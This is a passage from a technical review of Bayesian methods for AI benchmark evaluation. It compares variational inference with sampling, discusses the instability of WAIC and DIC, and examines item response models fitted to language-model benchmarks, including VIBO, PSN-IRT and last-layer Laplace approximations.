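On the simulated data, sampling and variational coordinate ascent agreed on every score, and both correctly found three clusters. Their coefficient estimates were close to the true values. The variational intervals were narrower than the sampled ones, most clearly in the cluster with the noisiest data.

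Parra-Aldana and Sosa call the information criteria of all three methods virtually indistinguishable, but the stochastic fit's WAIC is 530 points worse. The optimisation probably stopped too early. It ran for 15 steps of size ρ_t = (t + 25.8)^(−0.7), so about a quarter of the weight was still on the starting values at the end. The mean-field assumption can't explain the gap, because coordinate ascent uses the same family of distributions.

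The farm data have no clear clusters, and the methods disagree on how many to use. Gibbs sampling put most of the probability on seven to nine clusters, while the ELBO was highest with five. Parra-Aldana and Sosa later describe three as the true number, although nobody knows the true number for real farms.

The sampler's mean squared error on the farms is also strange, because it is almost five times that of the variational fit even though their WAICs are similar. One possible cause is *label switching*. The numbering of the clusters is arbitrary, so a long chain can swap clusters 1 and 2 partway through. Averaging the coefficients of "cluster 1" over all draws then mixes two different clusters. This wouldn't affect WAIC, which uses the likelihood of each draw separately. If this is what happened, the large error comes from how the draws were summarised, and the variational fit did not really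 predict better.

Variational inference also distorts the dependence between groups. Suppose two farms certainly belong together, but the data don't show whether they belong to cluster A or B. The exact probability that they share a cluster is 1. A mean-field fit that gives each farm a 50% chance of either cluster would put it at 0.5, because it treats the two assignments as independent. The fit can avoid this error by assigning both farms firmly to A, but it then loses the uncertainty about which cluster they belong to. Parra-Aldana and Sosa found that coordinate ascent settled on rigid partitions more quickly than sampling and understated the uncertainty.

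### How much of the speed gap is real

Coordinate ascent was about 2,350 times as fast as Gibbs sampling on the simulated data because it ran for 20 iterations, while the sampler ran for 50,000. One iteration took nearly the same time with both methods, roughly 9 milliseconds for Gibbs and 10 for coordinate ascent.

A shorter chain might have been enough. *Variational Inference for Functional Data Clustering via Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (Xian, 2026) used 5,000 iterations for a comparable problem, grouping curves into an unknown number of clusters. At the speed of the Gibbs sampler above, 5,000 iterations would take 47 seconds. The ELBO of a clustering model can also have many local peaks, so a careful user would run coordinate ascent from perhaps ten starting points, which would take two seconds. With both changes, the gap would be about 24-fold, which is still large but much smaller.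 The sampler was also hand-written, so its run times are weak evidence of how long a well-tuned general tool such as NUTS would take.

### Why WAIC and DIC are unstable

Both criteria combine a measure of fit with a penalty for complexity, and both calculate the penalty from the spread of the posterior. If D(θ) is −2 times the log-likelihood, then

DIC = D(posterior mean) + 2 p_D, where p_D = average of D over the posterior − D(posterior mean)

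The quantity p_D is the effective number of parameters. A fit with the right means but the wrong spread gets this penalty wrong.

In the eight-domain safety example, with the spread between domains, τ, known to be 0.2, the exact p_D is 2.4. Mean-field inference gives 1.6 in the centred form and 2.6 in the non-centred form. Choosing τ separately for each fit by maximising the ELBO, as in the earlier calculation, reverses the order, giving 3.1 for the centred form and 1.7 for the non-centred form. Rewriting the same model can therefore change its DIC penalty by two or three points.

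The errors in the farm results are of a similar size. Parra-Aldana and Sosa write that sampling had the lowest WAIC and DIC, but while its WAIC was 3.8 points lower than that of coordinate ascent, its DIC was 4.6 points higher. The methods fitted the same kind of model to the same data, so differences of this size can come from the computation alone. An analyst who compared a sampled fit of one model with a variational fit of another could easily mistake such differences for evidence about the models.

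### Coverage over 100 data sets

Battaglia and colleagues measured coverage for a multilevel regression by simulating 100 data sets, each with 82 observations in four groups. Their model had three coefficients shared by all groups and three further effects for each group, and the outcomes were again continuous. The 90% intervals from NUTS had coverage of 0.93 for the shared coefficients and 0.89 for the group effects, compared with 0.63 and 0.65 for mean-field inference.

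They don't report interval widths, but coverage roughly indicates how narrow the intervals are. If the estimates are normally distributed around the true values, a nominal 90% interval with 63% coverage is about 55% as wide as it should be.

Sampling with NUTS was also fast, producing 28 effective draws per second on a cloud machine with eight accelerator cores. At that rate, the recommended 400 effective draws would take about 14 seconds.

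The paper's main purpose is to correct the mean-field fit. Its method simulates a new observation from the fit's predictions, updates the fit, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. The spread of the final estimates over many runs approximates the posterior. The method raised coverage to 0.90 for the shared coefficients and 0.86 for the group effects, and it produced 134 draws per second.

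Battaglia and colleagues also tested binary outcomes, using logistic regression on five real data sets with 100 training examples each. The mean-field fit's prediction loss on held-out data was within 1% of the sampled fit's on four data sets and 3.3% worse on the fifth. But by one measure, the mean-field fit was roughly 2 to 18 times as far from the NUTS posterior as the corrected fit was. Since the true coefficients of real data are unknown, this experiment can't measure coverage. It does show that accurate predictions of held-out answers are no evidence that a fit's credible intervals are right.

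### Variance components in other models

Several other studies find that variance components are harder to estimate than averages. *Bayesian Variational Inference for Mixed Data Mixture Models* (2025) measured the coverage of 95% regions over 100 runs. In one scenario, variational coverage was close to 95% for every type of parameter except the clusters' covariance matrices, for which it fell to 57% with 20,000 observations. Gibbs sampling had similar trouble with these matrices, so the mean-field approximation can't fully explain the low coverage.

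Choice data are closer to pass-or-fail scores because their outcomes are categories. In one simulation in *Conjugating Variational Inference for Large Mixed Multinomial Logit Models and Consumer Choice* (2026), a measure of how much consumers differ had a true value of 36.2, but the variational estimates were 14.3 and 16.2, depending on the prior. The sampler failed to converge on this example, so there is no exact posterior for measuring how much of the error came from the approximation. In another simulation, the sampler converged, and the variational estimates were close to the sampled ones.

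*Fitting Large Nonlinear Mixed Effects Models Using Variational Expectation Maximization* (2026) tested an item response model on 500 simulated data sets. The 95% intervals contained the true values less than 95% of the time, which the paper attributes mainly to how it constructs the intervals. It had to hold two variance components fixed to get usable intervals for the other parameters, so it reports no coverage for those two.

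Xian's results are more favourable to variational inference. Across 50 simulated data sets in each of three settings, it produced clusters and parameter estimates that agreed closely with those from MCMC, with much less computation. But the variational method estimates only a single best value for the parameter for correlation within a curve, so it doesn't measure the uncertainty in that parameter.

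### What goes wrong in an AI evaluation

Evaluators often need the variance components themselves. In the formula from Hardy and colleagues, the reliability of a ranking depends on the variance between models relative to several error terms. If that variance is 1 and the error terms add up to 0.25, reliability is 0.80. If a fit estimated the variance between models at 40% of its true value, the same understatement as in the consumer-choice example, and the error terms stayed the same, the estimated reliability would fall to 0.62. The evaluator might then pay for more tasks that the ranking doesn't need, even if every model's average score was correct.

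Errors in model comparison matter most when the scores are close. In HoF-Bench, the beta-binomial model beat the binomial one by 155 in expected log predictive density, or about 310 points on the WAIC scale used here. An error of two or three points in the penalty couldn't change that choice, but an error as large as the stochastic fit's 530 points could. When two models are only a few points apart, evaluators should fit both by sampling before choosing.

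## Item response models of benchmarks fitted by variational inference

The HiBayES models have at most about 200 parameters. An item response model gives every benchmark item its own parameters, so it can have tens of thousands, and variational inference is a common way to fit it. The fits are quick, but very different sets of parameter values can match the same answers equally well, and a single fit shows only one such set.

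### One, two or three parameters per item

From here on, θ is the ability of one AI model and b is the difficulty of one item. The function logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds into a probability. The standard models give the probability of a correct answer as

- one parameter per item (1PL, the Rasch model): logistic(θ − b)
- two parameters per item (2PL): logistic(a(θ − b))
- three parameters per item (3PL): c + (1 − c) logistic(a(θ − b))

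The *discrimination* a controls how sharply the success rate rises with ability. The guessing parameter c is the success rate of an extremely weak model, for example 0.25 on a question with four options. For an item with b = 0, a = 2 and c = 0.25, the formulas give:

| Formula | Strong model (θ = 1) | Weak model (θ = −1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1PL | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 2PL | 88% | 12% | 76 points |
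| 3PL | 91% | 34% | 57 points |

Under the 2PL model, one answer adds a²P(1 − P) to the precision of the ability estimate, where a is the item's discrimination, P is the probability of success and precision is one over the variance. When P = 0.5, an item with a = 2 adds 1 and an item with a = 1 adds 0.25, so it takes four of the second to add as much precision as one of the first. Evaluators use this formula to build short tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) needed only about ten adaptively chosen items to recover a model's full score on several safety benchmarks. Tests can be shortened this way only if the estimates of a are good.

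### Few models and thousands of items

Psychologists developed item response models for exams with many people and few questions. The science part of the 2015 PISA study, for example, has 519,334 students and 183 questions. AI benchmarks instead test few AI models on many questions. For the MMLU-Pro table of 48 AI models and 12,257 questions, a 2PL model has 24,562 unknowns and a 3PL model has 36,819.

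Each ability is then estimated from 12,257 answers, but each item's parameters are estimated from only 48. If P(1 − P) averages 0.2 in the 1PL model, the standard error is about 0.02 for an ability when the difficulties are known, and about 0.32 for a difficulty when the abilities are known.

Discrimination is even harder to estimate. If every model above some ability passes an item and every model below it fails, the likelihood keeps rising as the discrimination parameter a grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. An item that every model passes has no finite difficulty estimate either. Both cases are more common with few models.

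Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the resulting instability with 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. They split the models in half, fitted a 2PL model to each half, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first fit. In the second fit, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With priors on the item parameters, they kept 68% and 76%. These were maximum-likelihood fits, so the instability comes from the data, not from a variational approximation.

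A 1PL model avoids the problem but may be too simple. Statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight safety benchmarks, although letting discrimination vary brought no improvement on HoF-Bench.

### Vania and colleagues' 29 test sets

*Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021) was an early large application. It fitted a single 3PL model to 29 English-language test sets to find which could still separate the best models of the time. The 90 "responders" were five checkpoints from each of 18 models of the BERT and RoBERTa generation, four from during training and the one that did best on validation data. Checkpoints of the same model are far from independent. The test sets contain more than 70,000 examples, so the 3PL model has over 210,000 item parameters, three for each example.

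The variational family is mean-field:

q(θ, a, b, c) = ∏ᵢ q(θᵢ) · ∏ⱼ q(aⱼ) q(bⱼ) q(cⱼ)

Here i indexes responders and j indexes items. Each factor is a normal distribution, on a log scale for a and a log-odds scale for c, so a is positive and c is between 0 and 1. Vania and colleagues fitted the means and standard deviations in Pyro, a Python library for Bayesian modelling.

They first tried the item priors of an earlier study, normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1,000. Some runs were degenerate, so they switched to N(0, 1). They don't explain the failures, but the wide prior described real test items poorly. If guessing is ignored, it implies that an average model's chance of passing would be below 1% or above 99% on about 88% of items.

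N(0, 1) has the opposite weakness, since it implies that an average model's success rate lies between 12% and 88% on 95% of items, again ignoring guessing. But about 16% of the examples in NewsQA, one of the test sets, received no correct answers from any responder. The prior pulls the estimated difficulty of these examples towards the middle, and with only 90 responders the data may not fully overcome this pull.

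The widths of these posteriors are also hard to interpret. Vania and colleagues weighted each item's log-likelihood by the inverse of its test set's size to stop large test sets from dominating. An example from MC-TACO, which has 9,442 test examples, therefore gets about 1/189 of the weight of one from COPA, which has 50, even though the same 90 responders answered both. The resulting intervals are not ordinary credible intervals, though the weighting may be reasonable for comparing test sets.

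The study's main result was that Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO had the most examples that could separate strong models, while SNLI, MNLI and CommitmentBank were largely saturated. To check this, Vania and colleagues refitted the item response model without the strongest responders. Their measure of how well each test set separates top models correlated at 0.955 between the two fits. Removing examples that all responders got right or all got wrong also changed the results little. Both checks compare point estimates from the same method, so they can't detect an error that affects every fit, such as intervals that are too narrow.

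### VIBO and amortised inference

Wu, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Item Response Theory*, introduced a method called VIBO for large data sets of human answers. They extended the work in Wu, Davis and colleagues (2021), *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference*. VIBO lets the distribution of a person's ability depend on the item parameters. If r is one person's answers, θ that person's ability and d the parameters of all items, the bound is

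log p(r) ≥ E_q[ log p(r | θ, d) ] − E_q(d)[ KL( q(θ | d, r) ‖ p(θ) ) ] − KL( q(d) ‖ p(d) )

The first term rewards predicting the answers, and the other two penalise moving the ability and the item parameters away from their priors. (Both papers print plus signs before the last two terms, but their proof requires minus signs.)

Fitting a separate mean and standard deviation for every person would be slow with half a million people. VIBO instead uses *amortised inference*, which trains one network to produce these numbers for anyone:

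1. Draw the item parameters from q(d).
2. For each item, feed its parameters and the person's answer into the network, which outputs a normal distribution over the person's ability.
3. Multiply these distributions. The result is again normal, and its precision is the sum of their precisions.
4. Draw an ability from the result, estimate the bound, and adjust the network and q(d) by gradient steps.

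After training, the network can estimate a new person's ability without another optimisation. Amortisation cut fitting time by a factor of 1.7 to 15 across five data sets.

The table compares VIBO with sampling and with *expectation-maximisation* (EM), which alternates between averaging over possible abilities and re-estimating the item parameters. All three methods fitted a 2PL model. Accuracy is the share of held-out answers that the fitted model predicted correctly.

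| Data set | People × items | VIBO time | Sampling time | EM time | Accuracy (VIBO / sampling / EM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar quiz | 669,498 × 95 | 47 min | 144 h | 112 min | 93 / 93 / 90% |
| PISA science | 519,334 × 183 | 5.2 h | 108 h | 8 min | 73 / 73 / 64% |
| WordBank (children's vocabulary) | 5,520 × 797 | 2.9 min | 8.8 min | 11 min | 88 / 88 / 83% |
| Duolingo | 2,587 × 2,125 | 7.2 min | 13 min | 35 min | 89 / 89 / 83% |
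| University exam | 1,254 × 98 | 1.8 min | 2.1 min | 13 s | 83 / 82 / 74% |

VIBO matched sampling in accuracy on every data set, but it was much faster only with hundreds of thousands of people. The difference in running time was largest on simulated data with 1.56 million people, where sampling took 217 hours and VIBO took 800 seconds. On the three smaller data sets, sampling took at most about three times as long as VIBO.

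The sampler ran for only 100 warm-up steps and 200 draws, which falls short of the 400 effective draws that Vehtari and colleagues recommend. It also ran a single chain, which doesn't allow a check of convergence across chains. A proper run would take longer, so the table understates the speed advantage of variational inference. The short run also makes the sampler's estimates a weak standard for judging accuracy.

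AI benchmarks have far fewer rows than any of these data sets. With 100 simulated people, the correlation between VIBO's ability estimates and the true abilities was only 0.58. The 2020 paper attributes this to amortisation, because the network needs data from around 500 people to learn, and recommends sampling when data are scarce. The 2021 paper attributes it to short training, and found that ten times as many passes through the data raised the correlation to 0.95, which is direct evidence for that explanation. In either case, sharing one network across test takers saves little computation when there are only 48 or 192 of them.

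Sampling is feasible for at least the simpler models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted 1PL models to AI benchmarks with NUTS, adding a guessing parameter for multiple-choice questions, and every fit passed its convergence checks.

### Do VIBO's ability intervals have the right width?

In the 2021 VIBO experiments, Wu and colleagues multiplied both KL terms in the bound by 0.5, so it is no longer a sound basis for credible intervals. For a person's ability, this is equivalent to counting every answer twice. When the data dominate the prior, it halves the variance, so a 95% interval is only 71% as wide as it should be. If nothing else were wrong, its coverage would be about 83%.

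They chose the weight because it improved predictions. On simulated data, accuracy on held-out answers was 77.7% with a weight of 0.5 and 65.4% with the correct weight of 1. The form of the bound may explain this surprisingly large drop in accuracy. The bound covers one person, so summing it over everyone subtracts the item penalty once per person, while the ELBO for the whole table subtracts it only once. As printed, the bound therefore pulls the item parameters much too strongly towards their priors.

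For each unanswered item, Wu and colleagues put the prior N(0, 1) into the product. Each of these factors adds a precision of 1, although the paper describes them as adding no information. Taken literally, this would give someone with 50 unanswered questions an ability estimate with a standard deviation of at most 0.14, even if they had answered nothing. An evaluator who adapts VIBO to a leaderboard with missing results should leave those factors out and include the prior once.

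### Equivalent solutions and local optima

Changing the sign of a, θ and b together leaves the log-odds, a(θ − b), unchanged. For example, the log-odds are 2 both when a = 2, θ = 1 and b = 0 and when a = −2, θ = −1 and b = 0. If the priors are symmetric around zero, the posterior therefore has two equally high peaks, and the best AI model has the highest ability at one peak and the lowest at the other.

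A normal approximation fits one peak and misses the other. This lowers the ELBO by only log 2, or about 0.69, regardless of the number of items. Both solutions predict the same answers, so neither the ELBO nor a test on held-out answers can show whether the scale is reversed. A complete flip is easy to spot and correct, since the reported abilities fall as accuracy rises.

The problem is worse when each model has several abilities. The log-odds then contain a sum such as a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂, which doesn't change if the vectors a and θ are rotated by the same angle. For example, θ = (1, 0) with a = (2, 1) gives 2, and so does θ = (0, 1) with a = (−1, 2). If the priors are equally wide in every direction, all rotations are equally probable, so the first ability might be mathematical skill in one fit and a mixture of mathematics and coding in the next.

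Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *SkillEval* with 3,811 language models and 9,523 items. They repeatedly trained IRTNet, a neural item response model with 232 to 1,024 abilities per AI model, and compared each ability across runs. The average correlation was about zero. The best possible rotation raised it only to between 0.10 and 0.43, so the runs differed by more than a rotation. Both IRTNet and the paper's own method, SkillEval, learn point estimates, not posteriors, but a variational fit has the same symmetries.

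A 2PL fit can end in a bad solution where the discriminations are close to zero, as if ability made no difference. The 2PL formula separates strong from weak models through the product aθ of discrimination and ability. The gradient of this product with respect to a is θ, and its gradient with respect to θ is a. If both are near zero, the data have little effect on either, and priors centred on zero keep them there.

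Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, seem to have run into this. They used answers from about 100 language models on 53 benchmark slices, each a set of questions in one language and, for Global MMLU, one subject area. They compared variational fits from the Python package py-irt with fits that estimate only the posterior's peak. With 1PL models, the two methods agreed well on difficulty, with an average rank correlation of 0.93. For discrimination, the average was 0.13 with 2PL and −0.02 with 3PL, because variational inference pulled the estimates towards zero or below. The average correlation for difficulty with 3PL was also near zero, at −0.06.

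An average near zero could also come from sign flips, since slices with correlations near +1 and −1 would cancel. The guessing parameter's average correlation of 0.72 is consistent with this explanation, because a flip leaves that parameter unchanged. Correcting any flips and then checking each slice would show whether this happened.

The comparison doesn't prove that variational inference was at fault, because the peak-finding fits, unlike the variational fits they were compared with, forced discrimination to be positive. Vania and colleagues also used this constraint, but in a variational fit.

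Wu and colleagues report another failure that may come from optimisation. When they made ability and item parameters independent in VIBO's amortised variational family, the correlation between estimated and true values fell from above 0.9 to below 0.1. They conclude that the dependence is critical. But their version without amortisation also treats abilities and items as independent, and in the 2020 paper it recovered parameters better than standard VIBO did, so independence alone can't explain the collapse. VIBO's prior makes negative discriminations as likely as positive ones, so the fit could have flipped signs or become stuck near zero.

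### Constraints, anchors and multiple starts

Forcing every discrimination a to be positive, for example by modelling log a, removes the sign flip. But some discriminations are negative. Stronger models fail an item more often if its answer key is wrong, and a positive a can't represent that. Safety data can have the same pattern on a large scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that abilities on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, correlated negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with abilities on two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests. In a joint fit with one ability, a positivity constraint would probably push the discriminations of one group of items towards zero. It may be better to constrain only one item whose direction is certain, or to flip the whole solution after fitting if necessary.

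Fixing the direction of one item is a simple form of *anchoring*. With several abilities, an evaluator has to anchor each one. SkillEval ties 100 abilities to named skills and lets an item depend only on the skills that a language model assigned to it. With this anchoring, the correlation between runs was 0.96. SkillEval's predictions were about as accurate as IRTNet's for known items. For new items, its accuracy was 1.8 points lower because it can't use all its abilities for every item.

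Vania et al. and Fonseca Rivera et al. both found that tighter priors help prevent estimates from diverging. But symmetric priors don't remove the sign flip, and a tight prior around zero can make the collapse of aθ more likely. A prior for discrimination centred on a positive value avoids both problems.

More flexible variational families can in principle cover several peaks of the posterior. Wu and colleagues tried *normalizing flows*, which transform a normal distribution into other shapes, and accuracy on held-out answers rose by at most 1.3 points. They didn't test whether the fitted distributions covered additional peaks.

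The most general remedy is to run the optimisation from several random starting points. After flipping solutions where necessary so that ability rises with accuracy, an evaluator can compare the ELBOs and the estimates. If one run has a clearly higher ELBO, the others stopped at worse solutions. If the ELBOs are equal but the estimates still differ, the data don't determine which is right, and the interval from any single run is too narrow. Ten starts are often enough, but if only 30% of starts reach the best solution, all ten will miss it about 3% of the time.

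Sampling chains can also get stuck at one peak. Suppose two of four chains settle near a model ability of 1 and the other two near −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. R-hat is then about 11.6, far above the limit of 1.01. But if each chain is equally likely to end at either peak, all four will end at the same one an eighth of the time, and R-hat will be close to 1. This is harmless if the peaks differ only by a sign flip, but chains can also all miss a peak that matters. Users of variational inference often run a single fit, so they have no second fit to compare it with.

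### Which results did these studies validate?

Most of the evidence for variational item response models concerns point estimates and predictions. Vania and colleagues compared their estimates across fits, and Dhar and colleagues compared theirs with those of another method. Wu and colleagues measured how well estimated abilities correlated with true abilities in simulations, and how accurately missing answers were predicted.

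These results don't show that the intervals are right. Correlation with the true abilities doesn't use the intervals, and missing-answer accuracy depends on them only weakly. With VIBO's KL weight set to zero, which reduces the method to maximum likelihood and removes the uncertainty, accuracy on simulated data was still 75.8%, compared with 77.7% at the chosen setting.

In one test, Wu and colleagues tried to check uncertainty by simulating new answers from the VIBO and sampling posteriors and comparing the average number of correct answers per person and per item. The methods agreed closely except on the Duolingo data, which has almost as many items as people. An AI benchmark has even more items relative to the number of test-takers. But these averages mostly test the centre of the posterior, so a fit could pass even if its ability intervals were half the correct width.

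Bootstrapping can give rankings useful error bars without a posterior. *DualEval* (2026) refitted an item response model to 100 bootstrap samples of the questions in each domain. The top three and bottom three AI models moved by at most one rank, but in three of the four domains the 95% intervals for models in the middle spanned four to six ranks. These intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of questions.

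Coverage tests exist for related models. In simulations for *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), 95% intervals mostly had close to 95% coverage with 100 to 200 families of language models. However, that study used conventional standard errors, and it had few item parameters to estimate because it used only eight or ten benchmark scores. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) studied a model of word meanings that multiplies unknown vectors together, as a 2PL model with several abilities does. Mean-field inference understated the uncertainty in that model compared with sampling.

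There is less evidence for variational fits of AI benchmarks. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, notes that an earlier comparison of sampling, variational inference and VIBO on language-model benchmarks reported only point estimates. An evaluator can measure coverage directly by simulating answer tables with known abilities. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) used the same approach to measure coverage for ADVI on the eight-schools model. Dhar and colleagues fitted all 159 of their main models in under one CPU-hour. At that rate, fitting 100 simulated tables of similar size would take less than 40 CPU-minutes.

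## A Laplace approximation for 12 models and 29,309 benchmark items

Mandujano Reyes adds credible intervals to an item response model that a neural network has already fitted to the answers of 12 AI models. The Laplace approximation used for this takes little computation, and with the right settings, its predicted probabilities for individual answers are well calibrated. But the main result, that the data clearly separate only 2 of the 66 pairs of AI models, is hard to reconcile with the data, and the ability intervals are probably far too wide.

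### Two networks and a four-parameter formula

The underlying model, PSN-IRT, comes from Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*. They tested 12 language models, from the weak Vicuna-7B to DeepSeek-V3, on 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items. One network takes the identity of an AI model and outputs its ability θ. The other takes the identity of an item and outputs its discrimination a, difficulty b, guessing parameter c and *feasibility* d, which is the success rate of an extremely strong model. A final step combines the five numbers:

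P(correct) = c + (d − c) × logistic(a(θ − b))

A feasibility below 1 allows for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. The average MMLU item has a = 1.20, b = −0.84, c = 0.24 and d = 0.89. On such an item, a model with an ability of 3 succeeds 88% of the time, and one with an ability of −3 succeeds 29% of the time.

PSN-IRT predicted 80% of held-out answers correctly. Zhou and colleagues got only 71% to 72% when they fitted the same four-parameter formula by maximum likelihood, sampling, variational inference or VIBO, so the gain must come from how the network estimates the parameters. They reported only point estimates for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the variational intervals matched the sampled ones.

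PSN-IRT should estimate the models' abilities well but the item parameters poorly, because it has at most 12 answers from which to estimate each item's four parameters. In simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026), the error in item parameters shrank only with the inverse square root of the number of AI models.

Zhou and colleagues checked stability by retraining on random subsets of the items. With 70% of the items, the new estimates correlated with the originals at 0.95 for difficulty and 0.74 for discrimination. But every retraining used answers from the same 12 models, so this check doesn't measure the uncertainty from having so few models.

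### Adding uncertainty to the last layer

Mandujano Reyes trained PSN-IRT on 70% of the items, which gives the 29,309 in the title of this section, and then added uncertainty in three steps:

1. Freeze everything except the last layer. The ability of model i is now a weighted sum of 128 learned features, θᵢ = w · hᵢ, and only the weights w are uncertain.
2. Apply the Laplace approximation to w, which gives the weights a covariance matrix Σ.
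3. The ability θᵢ then has a normal posterior with variance hᵢᵀ Σ hᵢ.

A second fit does the same for the item parameters. Each fit treats the other side's values as known.

This *last-layer Laplace approximation* needs no retraining. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) found that it added negligible computing time to image classifiers and usually performed better than a Laplace approximation over all the weights. They recommend tuning the variance of the prior on the weights, and advise against ignoring the correlations between weights because doing so made results significantly worse. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the method is limited because it assumes a posterior with a single, normal peak and ignores uncertainty in the learned features.

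### Which parameters can vary together?

To check the fits, Mandujano Reyes predicted 5,000 held-out answers. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, across groups of predictions with similar probabilities, between a group's average prediction and its share of correct answers. An error of 0.05 means the predicted probabilities are off by five percentage points on average. The *log loss* is the average of −log(probability given to the actual answer), so lower is better.

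| Uncertain quantities | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (the trained network) | not reported | 0.285 |
| Ability | 0.05–0.07 | 0.258 |
| Discrimination and difficulty | 0.18–0.26 | 0.383 |
| Difficulty only | about 0.08 | 0.293 |
| All of them, in one joint fit | 0.18–0.25 | 0.467 |

Calibration is poor whenever discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) vary together, because the formula multiplies a by θ − b. If we ignore guessing and feasibility, a model with θ = 3 answering an item with a = 2 and b = 1 has log-odds of 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, a success rate of 98%. Items with a = 1 and b = −1, or a = 4 and b = 2, give the same log-odds. Answers from models of this ability can't distinguish the three items, so the posterior follows a curve through all three points.

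A normal distribution can only stretch along a straight line. The line that touches the curve at the fitted values is a = 2 + t, b = 1 + t, where the log-odds are

(2 + t)(2 − t) = 4 − t²

The prediction falls as t moves away from 0 in either direction, reaching 50% at t = 2 and t = −2. If t has a standard normal distribution, the average prediction falls from 98% to 91%. For items that a model almost always fails, the same effect raises the prediction. Mandujano Reyes found this pattern in the combined fit, whose high and low predictions were both too close to 50%.

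The paper holds discrimination fixed and lets only difficulty vary. This repairs the predictions, but it leaves out the uncertainty in discrimination, which is especially hard to estimate from 12 answers. There are at least two alternatives. One is to write the log-odds as slope × θ + intercept, as Takayama and Shimizu do. With the abilities fixed, the log-odds are then linear in the two unknowns, so the problem disappears for this part of the formula. The other is to make predictions with a linear approximation. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) argue for this in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, because a common way of computing the curvature already replaces the network with that approximation. In the example above, the linearised log-odds stay at 4 for every t.

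### Choosing informative items

The main use of the difficulty posterior is to choose items for a shorter benchmark. The *Fisher information* of an item is the precision that one answer adds to an ability estimate. Zhou and colleagues computed it from point estimates and picked the 1,000 items with the highest values. They compared the resulting ranking of AI models with one from human votes, using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Among strong models, τ was 0.90 for the selected items and 0.24 for random ones.

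With the weak models included, the selected items' advantage over the random items almost vanished, at 0.69 against 0.64. Among strong models, the values correspond to 20 correctly ordered pairs out of 21 for the selected items and 13 for the random items. Among all models, they correspond to 38 and 37 pairs out of 45. If both comparisons used the same selected items, these must have misordered six pairs that include a weak model, while the random items ordered all such pairs correctly. Items that separate strong models may not help to rank weak ones.

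Point estimates make this worse. For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, again ignoring guessing and feasibility, the information at an ability of 6.78 (the highest in the fit) is only 0.00009, because success is almost certain. At that ability, 88% of all items had information below 0.0001. Mandujano Reyes instead averages the information over the posterior for difficulty:

Ī(θ) = E[ I(θ; a, b, c, d) ], with b drawn from its posterior

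If the difficulty in the example has a standard deviation of 2, the average information is about 0.004, nearly 50 times as high, because the item may be much harder than the point estimate suggests. The share of items with near-zero information fell from 88% to 6.5% at the highest ability, and from 70% to 9% at the lowest. A difficulty posterior that is much too wide would have the same effect, so the apparent gain in stability may not be real.

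To test the two criteria, Mandujano Reyes ranked the 12 models on small sets of items and compared each ranking with the ability ranking from all items. In each cell, the first τ is for ranking by accuracy, and the second is for ranking by ability re-estimated with the item parameters fixed. The random column averages the paper's two sets of 20 draws.

| Items | Point-estimate information | Posterior-expected information | Random items |
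|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.68 / 0.56 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.53 / 0.64 | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.96 |
| 400 | 0.55 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.99 |

Averaging over the posterior beat the point estimate in all eight comparisons with at least 100 items. But the paper acknowledges that neither criterion reliably beats random selection. In fact, random selection did better in 19 of the 20 comparisons in the original table, and did worse by 0.001 in the other.

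According to the paper, any reasonable subset easily recovers the reference ranking because that ranking comes from the same fitted model and item parameters. This explains why random items do well, but not why the carefully chosen ones do worse. One likely reason is that choosing the items with the highest information favours those whose discrimination is overestimated, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found on safety benchmarks. Another likely reason is that the information applies to one level of ability, while the ranking covers models at very different levels.

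Adaptive item selection has had mixed results, even with more AI models. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) chose items separately for each model, based on its earlier answers. On AIR-Bench 2024, with 82 models, six chosen items gave a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark, compared with 0.73 for six random items. On SafetyBench, with 29 models, 3,000 chosen items gave 0.82, compared with 0.97 for random items. *MINCE* (2026), which shrinks benchmarks using as few as seven calibration models, found that random sampling did about as well as more elaborate selection at the sizes it recommends. With only 12 models, an evaluator should probably choose items at random.

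### Are 64 of 66 pairs really indistinguishable?

Mandujano Reyes counts a pair of models as separated if one has higher ability than the other with more than 95% probability. Only 2 of the 66 pairs meet this threshold, which Mandujano Reyes takes as support for the concern that benchmarks separate models poorly.

Simple accuracies, however, suggest that most pairs of models should be easy to separate. With 29,309 answers, the standard error of a model's accuracy is at most 0.29 percentage points, so the same 95% criterion would separate any two models more than about 0.7 points apart. With 20,000 answers, the standard error would be at most 0.35 points and the required gap about 0.8 points. The score variances that Zhou and colleagues report imply that the standard deviation of accuracy across models was about 21 points with the weak models included and about 3 points among the strong ones.

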